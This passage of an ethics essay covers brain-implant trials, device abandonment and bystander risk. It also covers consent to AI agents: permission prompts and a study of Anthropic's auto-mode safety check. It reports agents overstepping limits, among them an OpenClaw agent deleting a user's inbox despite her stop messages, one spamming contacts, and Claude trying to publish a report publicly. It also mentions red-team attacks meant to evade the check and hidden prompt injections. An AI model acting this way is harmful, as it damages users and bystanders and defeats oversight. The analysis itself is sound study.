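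ALS makes withdrawal harder still because many people with the disease lose their speech as it advances. A participant who can talk on the day of surgery may later need the implant to tell anyone that he wants it removed. Researchers can prepare by asking him early what he would want and making sure he has another way to communicate, such as an eye-tracking computer.

The best published safety figures come from an older system. Since 2004, the BrainGate group has tested the Utah array, a tiny grid of silicon spikes that sits in the brain and connects to a computer through a plug in the scalp. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface System* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) covers 14 participants with a combined 12,203 days of use, or about 33 years. They had 68 harmful events related to the device, six of them serious. The most common was skin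 irritation around the plug. Nobody died or became permanently more disabled because of the device, nobody had an infection inside the skull, and no safety problem required removing an implant.

This is reassuring about electrodes in general, but it can't settle how safe Neuralink's implant is. That wireless implant has no plug, so it should avoid the most common problem, but its threads moved in a way that a rigid grid can't. Synchron, another company, avoids open brain surgery by passing its device through a vein. In a 2023 study, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues followed four of its patients for a year and saw no serious harm and no movement of the device.

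Small samples limit all these findings, as in any early feasibility study. If a complication affects one recipient in ten, there is still about a 4% chance that none of 30 participants will have it. According to Saver and Saver, by 2026 fewer than 200 people had ever received a permanent BCI for controlling movement or machines.

Short follow-up is another limit. Neuralink's recruitment brochure for its first US trial describes an 18-month main study followed by five years of check-ups. That is long for a trial, but a 30-year-old participant may keep the device for life. In one analysis of neural implants that makers later recalled, the recall began an average of 15 years after FDA approval. Many of those approved devices were far simpler than a BCI.

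Researchers also know little about what it's like to live with a brain implant. *Clinical trials for implantable neural prostheses* (Ienca, Valle and Raspopovic, 2025) cites a review of 73 studies of users' experience. Only one included interviews with someone with an implant over the months after surgery, and those interviews were mainly about how easy the tasks were. Ienca and colleagues want trials to measure users' sense of control, mental effort and whether the device feels like their own, and to test how well it protects their data. A volunteer who asks how the implant might affect his sense of himself can therefore learn little beyond what a few earlier participants have described.

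### Science by press release

Musk announced Arbaugh's operation in two sentences on X, saying the first recipient was recovering well and early results were promising. In The Hastings Center's *The Neuralink Patient Behind the Musk*, the bioethicists Arthur Caplan and Jonathan Moreno call this inadequate for an unprecedented experiment on a vulnerable person. The public didn't know what animal research had justified the trial, which independent scientists had judged it ready, or how doctors would remove the device if the participant wanted to stop. Caplan and Moreno accept that the company broke no law, because the FDA doesn't require companies to publicly report early feasibility studies of devices. But they argue that an experiment doesn't meet basic ethical standards when the only source of information about it is the person paying for it, who has a huge financial stake in it.

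The thread retraction strengthened their complaint. It happened in February, but Neuralink didn't report it publicly until 8 May. Until then, people considering applying could read about Arbaugh's successes but not about the fault. The company may have told applicants privately, but independent engineers who might have spotted the cause couldn't examine the fault. Even in its May post, Neuralink didn't disclose how many threads had moved.

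Neuralink's defenders have a case too. The FDA reviewed the animal results, an ethics committee approved the study, and patients' privacy limits what a company can publish about a trial with one participant. One reader replied to Caplan and Moreno's essay that they had undervalued what the technology could do for people with quadriplegia. Participants have mostly spoken well of the implant. Arbaugh has said he can now play games and browse the web without waiting for help, and Sebastian Gomez, a medical student and one of the London patients, called it a "new piece of hope".

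Their testimony is good evidence that the device can help. But people who had a bad experience may be less willing to speak in public, and the company chooses which videos to post. Another reader of the essay asked how anyone could leave such a small and famous trial without risking a backlash from Musk or his followers. Regularly publishing results for every participant, including those who stop, would answer the factual part of the complaint without naming anyone.

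### When the support ends

In practice, the company rather than the participant is often the one to withdraw. An implant needs software, batteries, spare parts and people who know how to adjust it, and all of these may come from one supplier. Abandonment, the loss of that support after a trial or a company ends, can happen even when the device works.

Saver and Saver describe many reasons why people may lose support for their implants. A trial may fail to show a benefit, or the company may decide that the market is too small. The company may run out of money, or the lead researcher may move to another hospital. Health insurers seldom pay for experimental treatment and may not cover a newly approved device. The device may also become obsolete. By one estimate, replacing an outdated spinal cord stimulator costs $40,000. Patents and software licences can prevent anyone else from repairing a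 device.

Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of approaching seizures. When its maker, NeuroVista, went bankrupt, nobody was left to monitor the device or replace its batteries. Her husband offered to buy it, but the company refused, partly because it contained proprietary parts. Surgeons removed the implant, although she wanted to keep it. She said, "It was like taking away that part of myself that made me complete."

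The best-known case is Second Sight's Argus II, a retinal implant already on the market that gave some blind people a crude perception of light and shapes. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reported that more than 350 people had received the company's implants before it dropped the product and nearly went out of business.

| Implant | Why support ended | What happened to users |
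|---|---|---|
| NeuroVista's seizure monitor | Investors lost confidence and the company went bankrupt | Leggett had hers removed against her wishes |
| St. Jude Medical's depression stimulator | No significant benefit over the control group at six months | 44 people asked to keep it; the company offered rechargeable batteries but not maintenance or further surgery |
| Autonomic Technologies' headache stimulator | The company halted its trials in 2019 | More than 700 users could not get the software adjusted until another company bought the rights |
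| NeuroPace's epilepsy stimulator | The company ran into financial trouble during its trials | It donated devices, and doctors treated uninsured participants free |
| Second Sight's retinal implant | The company dropped the product | Users could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts |

When they consent, volunteers often don't take in the risk of losing access after the trial. In one study that Saver and Saver cite, about a third of implant participants couldn't recall any discussion of post-trial access, even within days or weeks of the conversation. People who hope for relief from their symptoms may pay little attention to what happens in five years.

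### Why the law offers little help

Abandoned participants have three places to look for a legal remedy, and Saver and Saver find little in any of them.

Tort law lets people sue for wrongful harm, but a doctor who warned a participant that support for an implant might end has usually met the duty to inform. The participant could claim that leaving him without support was negligent, but courts generally judge negligence by what other professionals do, and they have usually offered little. Doctors also have a duty not to abandon patients, but they can often meet it by giving notice, and it isn't clear that researchers have the same duty. Participants may also struggle to prove a physical injury, because what they have lost is often independence or a sense of who they are.

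Contract law seems to offer participants a stronger claim, but only if the company itself made the promise. Amgen ran trials of a Parkinson's drug delivered to the brain through surgically implanted tubes, and ended them after disappointing results. Some participants were convinced that the drug worked for them. Their consent form had mentioned a further 24 months of treatment, and one researcher had told them that Amgen would keep supplying the drug if it was at all effective. The FDA was willing to allow continued treatment, but Amgen refused. The courts sided with the company because it hadn't signed the consent form or made the promises itself, and its agreement with the researchers and their universities was separate. An implant maker could use the same defence.

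Federal research rules require researchers to tell participants how long a study should last and when they might end someone's participation, but not that a study may stop for purely commercial reasons. An ethics committee can refuse or withdraw its approval, but this gives it no leverage once the trial is over. The FDA judges whether a device is safe and effective, and its rules don't clearly require it to consider whether anyone will maintain the device.

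*Mind the Gap* (Wilkins, Coffin and colleagues, 2025) examines the mismatch between the ethical problems of implantable BCIs and the rules that ethics committees apply. Saver and Saver cite it for the worry that companies may develop and sell these devices faster than legal and ethical controls can adapt. The clearest gap is that a committee can approve a study as reasonably safe without asking what happens to the implants after the study ends.

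The Declaration of Helsinki is more demanding, requiring sponsors and researchers to arrange before a trial for continued access for participants who still need a treatment that the trial has shown to be beneficial and reasonably safe. It isn't law in the United States, and it doesn't say who decides what counts as beneficial. The 44 people who wanted to keep their depression stimulators thought the devices worked for them, but the trial found no significant benefit overall. Some may have improved for other reasons, and others may have been among a minority whom the device helped. An independent doctor could sometimes find out whether the device was helping a patient by switching it off and on without telling the patient when, provided the patient agreed and it was safe.

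### Exit plans and money set aside

Schönweitz, Ruess and colleagues (2024), in *Where Is the Exit?*, counted 23 neural implant trials registered in the United States from 2017 to 2024, and argue that every such trial needs a well-structured exit plan. The plan would settle, before the first operation, who will remove, maintain or replace the devices and for how long. Saver and Saver agree, but complain that such proposals rarely explain who will pay or how to enforce the plan against a bankrupt company.

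They propose securing the money before the trial begins. An ethics committee would require the company to post a bond, buy insurance or put funds in a separate escrow account, and could waive this only with a written justification. Participants could then draw on the money without suing anyone, even if the company no longer existed. The fund might pay for removing or maintaining the implant, or for switching to ordinary treatment.

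They would also have researchers state in the study plan and the consent form which results would lead them to end support, and let outside experts review such a decision. If another company buys the device, a "legacy programme" should carry the commitment over. Makers should agree on common parts, such as batteries, so that spares are still available if one company fails. Companies should also publish their exit plans, since fewer than a fifth of published deep brain stimulation studies describe how participants leave.

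In interviews about access after trials, some participants disagreed that companies owe them this, saying it was fair for people to bear some of the cost if researchers had told them in advance. This is the strongest form of the liberal argument, because a paralysed man may prefer an implant with no guarantee to no implant, and a rule that makes trials more expensive could take that choice away from him. But the argument assumes that he understood and remembered what he was agreeing to, and about a third of the participants in the recall study didn't.

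Whether escrow would price companies out depends on their size. A fund of $200,000 per participant, five times the estimate for replacing a spinal stimulator, would come to $6 million for 30 people. Neuralink, which raised $650 million in June 2025 alone, could easily afford that. NeuroPace spent 16 years and more than $315 million getting its device approved, and needing a few million more at the wrong moment could have hurt it. A university team might need a public funder to guarantee the money. Committees could use the waiver for a small team, as long as volunteers are told plainly that no fund exists.

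A participant with a full escrow account still can't get the decoding software repaired if the only engineers who understand it are no longer available. Requiring the company to deposit the software and technical documents along with the money would help, because another team could then attempt the repair.

### Is the brain a special case?

Saver and Saver warn against what they call neuroexceptionalism, the belief that brain technology needs stricter rules than the rest of medicine. Patients also grow attached to artificial limbs and heart implants, and drugs for depression or asthma can alter personality. People forget what they consented to in all kinds of medical care, and the Amgen participants lost access to a drug, not an implant. If regulators imposed stricter rules on neural implants alone, companies might invest in other products instead. Saver and Saver would therefore apply their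 exit rules to every technology whose users could be abandoned.

Ienca and colleagues stress that most neural implants affect the mind more than a pacemaker does, and that their software learns from the user's brain signals, so safety tests that suit a drug will miss some of the harm. The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. Trials of a brain implant should include tests of mood, agency and data security because the implant may affect all three. The duty to pay for an exit should depend on whether a person can stop using the product without surgery and without its maker. By that standard, a retinal implant or a pacemaker with a single supplier deserves the same protection as Neuralink's device.

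### Implants for healthy people

Musk has long described helping people with paralysis as a first step for Neuralink. His stated ambitions include faster thinking and merging human brains with AI. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, reports that Neuralink plans to explore implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the technology has proved consistently safe. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, thinks these ambitions are too far from reality to have nightmares about yet. Saver and Saver expect enhancement to be among the last uses to arrive, because so little is known about how to improve a healthy brain.

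An implant that lets Arbaugh, who is paralysed, move a cursor replaces a stick held in his mouth, which someone had to set up for him. A healthy person would be risking a stroke to do what their hand already does, so for now almost none of that risk would be offset by a benefit to them. They might still volunteer to help develop the technology for others, but a committee should then ask why the researchers can't recruit paralysed people, who would run a similar risk with some prospect of benefit.

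A healthy person would also live with the device for longer and have more operations. If each operation carried a 0.5% risk of serious harm (an invented figure) and each implant lasted ten years, a 30-year-old who used implants until 80 would need five operations, with a combined risk of about 2.5%. If each implant lasted only five years, he would need ten operations, and the risk would be about 4.9%. Someone with advanced ALS might need only one operation. The true difference could be larger, since repeated surgery in the same place may become more dangerous.

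The FDA knows how to count infections and bleeds, but it would find the benefits hard to judge because people will disagree about what a slightly better memory is worth. In a Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans thought that widespread use of brain chips to process information would be bad for society, and 83% wanted these implants to meet a higher testing standard than other medical devices. Mill wouldn't accept the majority's worry about society as a reason to stop a willing adult, but the testing standard concerns what sellers must prove before they offer the device to anyone.

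Implants may also be used for enhancement without a trial for that purpose. Once the FDA approves a device, American doctors may generally use it for other purposes, so a surgeon could offer an implant approved for paralysis to a healthy customer. That customer would have risk data from people with ALS and no data on the benefits for healthy people.

A healthy volunteer has one advantage over the patients in implant trials because he can wait. Each new model should be better than the last, and researchers will learn more about the device's long-term harms with every year that people who need it use it. A healthy volunteer would lose very little by waiting five years, while a person with ALS may not live that long.

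## What users of AI agents agree to

Someone can install an AI agent and give it access to their email, files and passwords in one evening, whereas Noland Arbaugh had months between accepting a brain implant over the phone and having the operation. Once the agent is installed, it may prompt the user to agree again dozens of times a day.

Users consent both at setup and while the agent works. At setup, they decide which files, accounts and credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open other services) the agent can reach. As it works, they approve or reject single actions, such as running a command or deleting a file, through permission prompts. The setup choices limit the worst that can happen, and each prompt gives the user a chance to prevent a particular harm.

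### Choosing what the agent can reach

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described using the AI agent OpenClaw. Users who wrote about the risks of the agent's access mostly described the access they had granted, rather than any damage the agent had done. They had set that access when they installed the program, not during a task. One user was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another complained that the default settings gave full control of the agent to anyone who found the computer's internet address.

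Users who were pleased with the results had often set limits first. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server so it couldn't reach their own files. Others kept giving their agents more access, including one who was arranging a phone number and debit card for the agent.

The finding about installation comes from one researcher's close reading of a small sample of the posts, and people who discuss OpenClaw on Reddit may know more about its risks than other users. But the conclusion is plausible, because an agent without access to a user's bank account can't empty it, whatever the user clicks later.

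If setup matters this much, so does whether users understand it. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Bloomberg that the main security breaches come from users not reading its guidelines, and that it is for "tech savvy people" who understand the risks (reported in The Star, *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*). He also hopes to turn it into something "even my mum can use". *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes three obstacles for people like her: not recognising a danger, not knowing the remedy, and lacking the skill to apply it. Better warnings would help with the first two but not the third.

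Even technical users make mistakes at this stage. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), thinks many people install OpenClaw on their own laptops without isolating it. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. Through such a page, a stranger could collect the owner's credentials and months of private messages, though the owner had only agreed to let a program access their accounts.

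### A deleted inbox and 500 messages

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to". The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

Yue's real inbox was much larger. An AI model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw compresses the earlier part of a long conversation. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation that her instruction disappeared during this compression. The agent then began deleting her emails. She sent it four messages in three minutes, from a question about what it was doing to "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued and she had to run to the computer to stop them.

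Readers later told Yue that she could have stopped OpenClaw with a built-in command, a message containing only the word "stop", according to Tom's Hardware. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said the test inbox had made her overconfident.

Yue had clearly refused permission to delete anything, but her refusal existed only as a sentence in the agent's memory. If she had given the agent read-only access to her email, losing that sentence would have done no harm. Her case shows that withdrawing consent from an agent can fail, even though it needs no surgery. A user can withdraw only through a working control that they know about.

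Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, started using OpenClaw in late January 2026. At first it sent him a news digest at 5.30 each morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. He later rewrote parts of the program to make it safer, and told Bloomberg he had realised it was dangerous rather than buggy.

Yue and Boyd both knew far more about software than the average user, so ignorance of computers can't explain what happened to them. Both gave the agent a bigger job after seeing it do a small one well. The small job was weak evidence of how the agent would handle the bigger one, for the same reason that 12 healthy sheep are weak evidence about a brain implant. Both suffered fairly little harm, although Boyd's wife and contacts were bystanders who hadn't agreed to anything.

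### Approving one action at a time

Permission prompts are supposed to prevent the harms that a careless setup allows. A click counts as informed consent only if the prompt makes clear what the user is agreeing to and the user pays attention to it.

Prompts often fail to do the first of these. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

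By Millum and Bromwich's standard, a user who runs the script knowing that it could do anything has still consented, but a user who thinks it is a harmless installation step may not have.

The other problem is that many users don't read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who work with software and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster. People may well be less careful than they admit in a survey, but 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain more control over the computer.

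Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make users check an agent's actions more carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, but the result also fits Conly's view that information alone doesn't correct people's mistakes about risk. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) offers another explanation, that users have to pursue their own goals with the agent while judging the safety of each step and foreseeing its consequences.

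One alternative is to let users write rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who approved or refused every action blocked 60% of these overreaching actions. For another group, an AI model let harmless actions through and referred the rest to the user, including all seven overreaching ones. This group blocked 54% of the seven. People who set their own rules blocked only 40%.

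The rules had little effect because 114 of the 140 that people wrote told the assistant to ask, which put the decision off. When the assistant did ask, people with rules approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. They also approved 24 of 56 actions that before the experiment they had said the assistant should never take. All three groups felt about equally in control.

No real money or messages were at stake in Yan's study, and some of the approvals were reasonable. For example, almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would regret. The results show that people's clicks often differ from their earlier wishes, but not whether people would later stand by the click or the wish.

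### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts for individual subscribers and small teams with "auto mode", and published its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the prompts come back.

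The main evidence was an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in a special test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran the automated check on the same commands.

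| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human reviewer after the check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check performed equally well throughout.

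Anthropic found that its customers approve 97% of permission prompts, but when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. About 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off.

The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model rated how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

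### How much the numbers prove

The testers worked in an environment that contained nothing of their own, and a developer might look more closely at a command that could delete a year of their work. Some testers may also have assumed, correctly, that nobody would let them do real damage during a study. But knowing that somebody was watching could have made them more careful, so the catch rate among ordinary users could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

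The fall from 17% to 5% is probably real, because it matches what users report about themselves. But Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to present the dangerous command. If the timing depended on how fast people worked, those who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

The 97% approval rate is not strong evidence of carelessness, since a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more with a question about what they want done than with one about a line of code.

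The advantage of the real sessions is that users had something to lose. But users chose their own mode, and those working on fragile systems may prefer to approve everything by hand, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is.

Anthropic ran the study and also sells the product. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more finished code changes, and Mill would have wanted to know how much the adviser gains from the advice. Outside companies ran some of the tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past the check, and the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the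 check, so that result is mostly due to the models.

Anthropic's earlier, less flattering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help its user. Auto mode's check missed 17% of them. It stopped only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. The company conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who already review every action carefully.

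Some people who stop approving an agent's individual actions still pay attention to what it does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

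That may be right, but the reasons people gave for interrupting were mostly about getting the job done. Most often, they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Someone who interrupts to correct a design may not be watching for danger. People who are comfortable with autonomous agents may also be more likely to keep using them for 750 sessions, so the figures don't show that experience itself changes anyone's habits.

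### When a program decides in the user's place

Depending on what the user has asked for, an automated check can go against their choice, protect them from a choice they didn't really make, or carry out their wishes better than their own clicks would.

Automatic approval is most open to the charge of betrayal when users have said that they want to decide. If someone tells an agent to ask before deleting anything, a program that approves deletions for them breaks that instruction, however accurate it is. Anthropic largely avoided this by leaving the setting alone for users who had deliberately fixed their own default, although some others who had picked a default may see a message asking whether they want to switch. For everyone else, Anthropic had also chosen the previous default, manual approval. Many people never change a default, so Anthropic was in practice deciding for them, and it has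 a greater duty to explain the change than if they had gone looking for the feature.

The check usually restricts the agent and not the user, so it is mostly wrong to call it paternalistic. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to a company drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next. The user had not wanted to publish the report, so the block did not limit anyone's freedom.

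Claude Code's auto mode is paternalistic in two situations. It sets aside users' own rules that are so broad they would allow almost any command, and its check should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the user's systems. This is soft paternalism, because a user who wants to take such an action can still do so by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand. These limits may be harder to get around for an employee whose company has chosen the settings.

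Whether the check serves users' wishes better than they do themselves depends on how well it can infer what they want. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive explanation can't win its approval. It is instructed to treat anything the user didn't ask for as unauthorised. When it failed in the 52 real cases, it had usually identified the danger but inferred more permission from the user's words than the user had given. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of code changes, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

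A check like this ought to do better than the user in cases like Yue's inbox. A separate program that kept her original message in full could have compared each deletion with it, even after the agent had lost the instruction. The program would have enforced her own decision, and at its best such a check is better described that way than as betrayal or paternalism.

Cases like Yan's, where people approve something they had earlier ruled out, are harder. Someone who says an assistant should never read their bank records, then lets it read them to help with a travel budget, may have clicked without thinking or may have changed their mind for a good reason. A check that always enforced the earlier answer would overrule people who had good reason to change their minds. It could instead mention the earlier answer and ask again in plain words.

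### The prompt and the consent form

Surgical patients consent to an operation beforehand, after someone has explained it, and the surgeon then decides the details without asking them to approve each step, as an AI agent's permission prompts do. Patients accept this because surgeons have trained for years, owe them a duty of care and can be sued. By this comparison, leaving routine approvals to a competent reviewer is a normal way to consent, and being asked about every step is unusual.

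But OpenClaw's users have no such protection, and a prompt that nobody reads can make matters worse by creating a record that the user approved the action. Kadaboina once built a system to record which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted, and recalls in *Anumati* (2026) that customers spent a median of under four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records proved that customers had accepted the terms, but not that they had understood them. When a company's own program approves an action, the company can no longer cite the user's click as consent, and it should be responsible for what the program approves.

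Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, argue that a person nominally "in the loop" provides oversight only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. Someone clicking through their fiftieth prompt has the power and the authority but usually lacks the knowledge. Yue had the knowledge and the authority but couldn't intervene from her phone.

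Asking less often would help, but not enough, since even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands. The remaining prompts would also have to be better. A prompt could show that the agent is about to delete 2,000 emails permanently, instead of showing a command. Developers could limit prompts to plans, which people do reject, and to actions that nobody can undo. Feinberg's sliding scale supports singling out irreversible actions. Reversibility also mattered to many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, who said they would give agents more freedom if they could limit them, see what they did and undo it.

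Agreeing to the automated check is itself a decision that needs informed consent, and a user can make it once, with time to think. For Claude Code, an honest notice might read:

> From now on, a second AI model will review the agent's actions, and it will usually not ask you first. In a test with clearly dangerous commands, it stopped 89%, while people who were not working on their own projects stopped 14%. In 52 real cases where an agent did more than its user wanted, an earlier version of the reviewer missed about one in six. If you already read every request carefully, you may be safer approving actions yourself. Either way, it is safer to back up anything you could not bear to lose and to give the agent access only to the accounts it needs.

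In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps for individual and team subscribers. Its published figures on auto mode's check come from coding, so a notice to someone connecting their inbox would have to say that the company measured the check on a different kind of work.

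## Risks to people who did not volunteer

Chris Boyd took a risk with his own phone when he gave his AI agent access to iMessage, but the agent also spammed his wife and other contacts. The argument for leaving volunteers alone covers only the risks they impose on themselves, so someone who accepts all of it can still object on behalf of the people the agent spammed.

### Direct and indirect harm

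An externality is a cost or risk that a choice puts on people who did not agree to it. Some are direct, meaning that the volunteer's own activity does the harm. For example, a participant in a vaccine study might pass a live virus to a housemate, or a volunteer's agent might forward a friend's private message. An attacker might also take over the agent and use it to break into somebody else's computer.

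Other risks are indirect because they depend on how people respond. Taxpayers may have to pay for the care of a volunteer disabled by an operation. A death in a trial can make patients distrust researchers. People who read about an experiment may copy it without understanding it. If patients buy an unproven drug instead of joining its trial, the trial may have too few participants to show whether it works.

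Indirect harm is usually a weaker reason than direct harm to stop a volunteer. An adult who copies a self-experiment has made their own choice, and almost everything people do costs the public something. Milder remedies are often available too. Beata Halassy's case report warns other patients against copying her, and a company can insure its volunteers so that taxpayers don't pay for their care. But indirect harm can lead to direct harm. Critics of RaDVaC's home-made vaccine worried that users who wrongly felt protected would infect other people.

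### Bystanders in medical research

In 2021 the US Office for Human Research Protections held a workshop on bystanders, which its *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) summarises. One speaker described a study of recycled water in the showers and toilets of student rooms, where the residents had consented but their visitors hadn't. In another example, researchers treat a dead donor's body to preserve one organ, but the treatment may also affect other organs that go to patients outside the study. Jonathan Kimmelman, a medical ethicist at McGill University, came to the subject through gene therapy, because patients can shed the modified viruses that carry the new genes.

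Bystanders have been harmed in research on a cure for HIV. Current drugs suppress the virus so well that people who take them don't pass it on. To test a possible cure, researchers ask participants to stop taking the drugs and watch whether the virus returns. If it does, a participant can infect a sexual partner. Donn Colby, a physician who works on these studies, told the workshop that two participants had infected their regular partners despite the researchers' counselling.

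The partner has nothing to gain from the study. *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* points out that a participant may at least hope for a remission, and that researchers normally don't tell partners about the risk or how to reduce it. One reason is that a warning could reveal the participant's HIV status. Colby described a Thai research centre that instead turns away people whose sexual behaviour is risky, tests participants often, and offers their partners counselling and drugs that prevent infection.

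Researchers could also treat the partners as participants, which would give them participants' legal protections. *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* rejects this as a pretence, since nobody is studying the partners or collecting information about them. It would also raise the question, which the medical ethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch put to the workshop, of whether a partner should be able to stop someone from joining a study. A veto would give one adult control over another's medical decisions. A warning would interfere much less and let the partner decide whether to use a condom or take preventive drugs. So a study could reasonably accept only people willing to have their partners told about the risk.

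### How much risk to a bystander is too much

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health asked a group of experts whether to fund a trial that would deliberately infect volunteers with Zika, a virus that can damage a fetus. The group thought volunteers could consent to the known risks, which were similar to those of a Phase 1 drug trial. But it wanted the risk to everyone else to be near zero, because other people couldn't know about the danger, guard against it or agree to it. The researchers couldn't meet that standard because nobody knew how long an infected volunteer could pass the virus to a sexual partner, so the group advised against the trial for the time being.

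Researchers can often reduce the risk of infecting others to nearly zero by isolating volunteers while they are contagious, though *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* notes that isolation is a heavy burden for the volunteers. Isolation is also hard to reconcile with the right to leave a study at any time. That right exists to protect participants, but someone who uses it while infectious puts strangers at risk. Fernandez Lynch thinks researchers have to plan for this before they infect anybody.

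She also thinks "near zero" is too strict in general. US rules let researchers study some people without their consent if the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life. She sees no reason to protect bystanders more strictly than research subjects who haven't consented. Tort law is even more permissive, allowing people to impose a risk on others if a reasonable person would, given the value of the activity and the safer alternatives.

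Seema Shah, a bioethicist who served on the Zika group, pointed out that people know about common risks and take precautions against them, but can't do so when a risk is new to them. Someone who lives far from any Zika outbreak, for example, has no reason to suspect that a new partner carries the virus. A strict standard therefore makes sense for unfamiliar risks, and most risks from experimental technology are unfamiliar to bystanders.

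### Whether ethics committees must count bystanders

US federal rules tell ethics committees to weigh the risks to research subjects, but mention no one else apart from fetuses and breastfed infants. *Third-Party Risks in Research* (Hausman, 2007) describes a University of Wisconsin committee that had to decide whether surgeons could give a monkey's liver to a dying patient. The surgeons hoped it would keep the patient alive until a human liver became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. The committee considered only the patient, after receiving assurances that other authorities knew about the wider risk.

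David Resnik and Richard Sharp had argued in 2006 that the general duty to avoid harming people obliges committees to consider anyone whom a study directly affects. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* takes a similar view of risks that researchers can identify and prevent. Hausman agrees that bystanders need protection but thinks ethics committees are the wrong bodies to provide it, for four reasons:

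1. Decisions about how much risk the public should bear are matters of policy, and committees have no way to coordinate their decisions or refer general questions to lawmakers.
2. Research on plants, animals or new materials can endanger the public too, and these committees don't review it.
3. A committee that also has to protect outsiders may protect its research subjects less well.
4. Research subjects have the safeguard of consent and bystanders don't, so bystanders need stricter standards, which a committee used to judging subjects might fail to apply.

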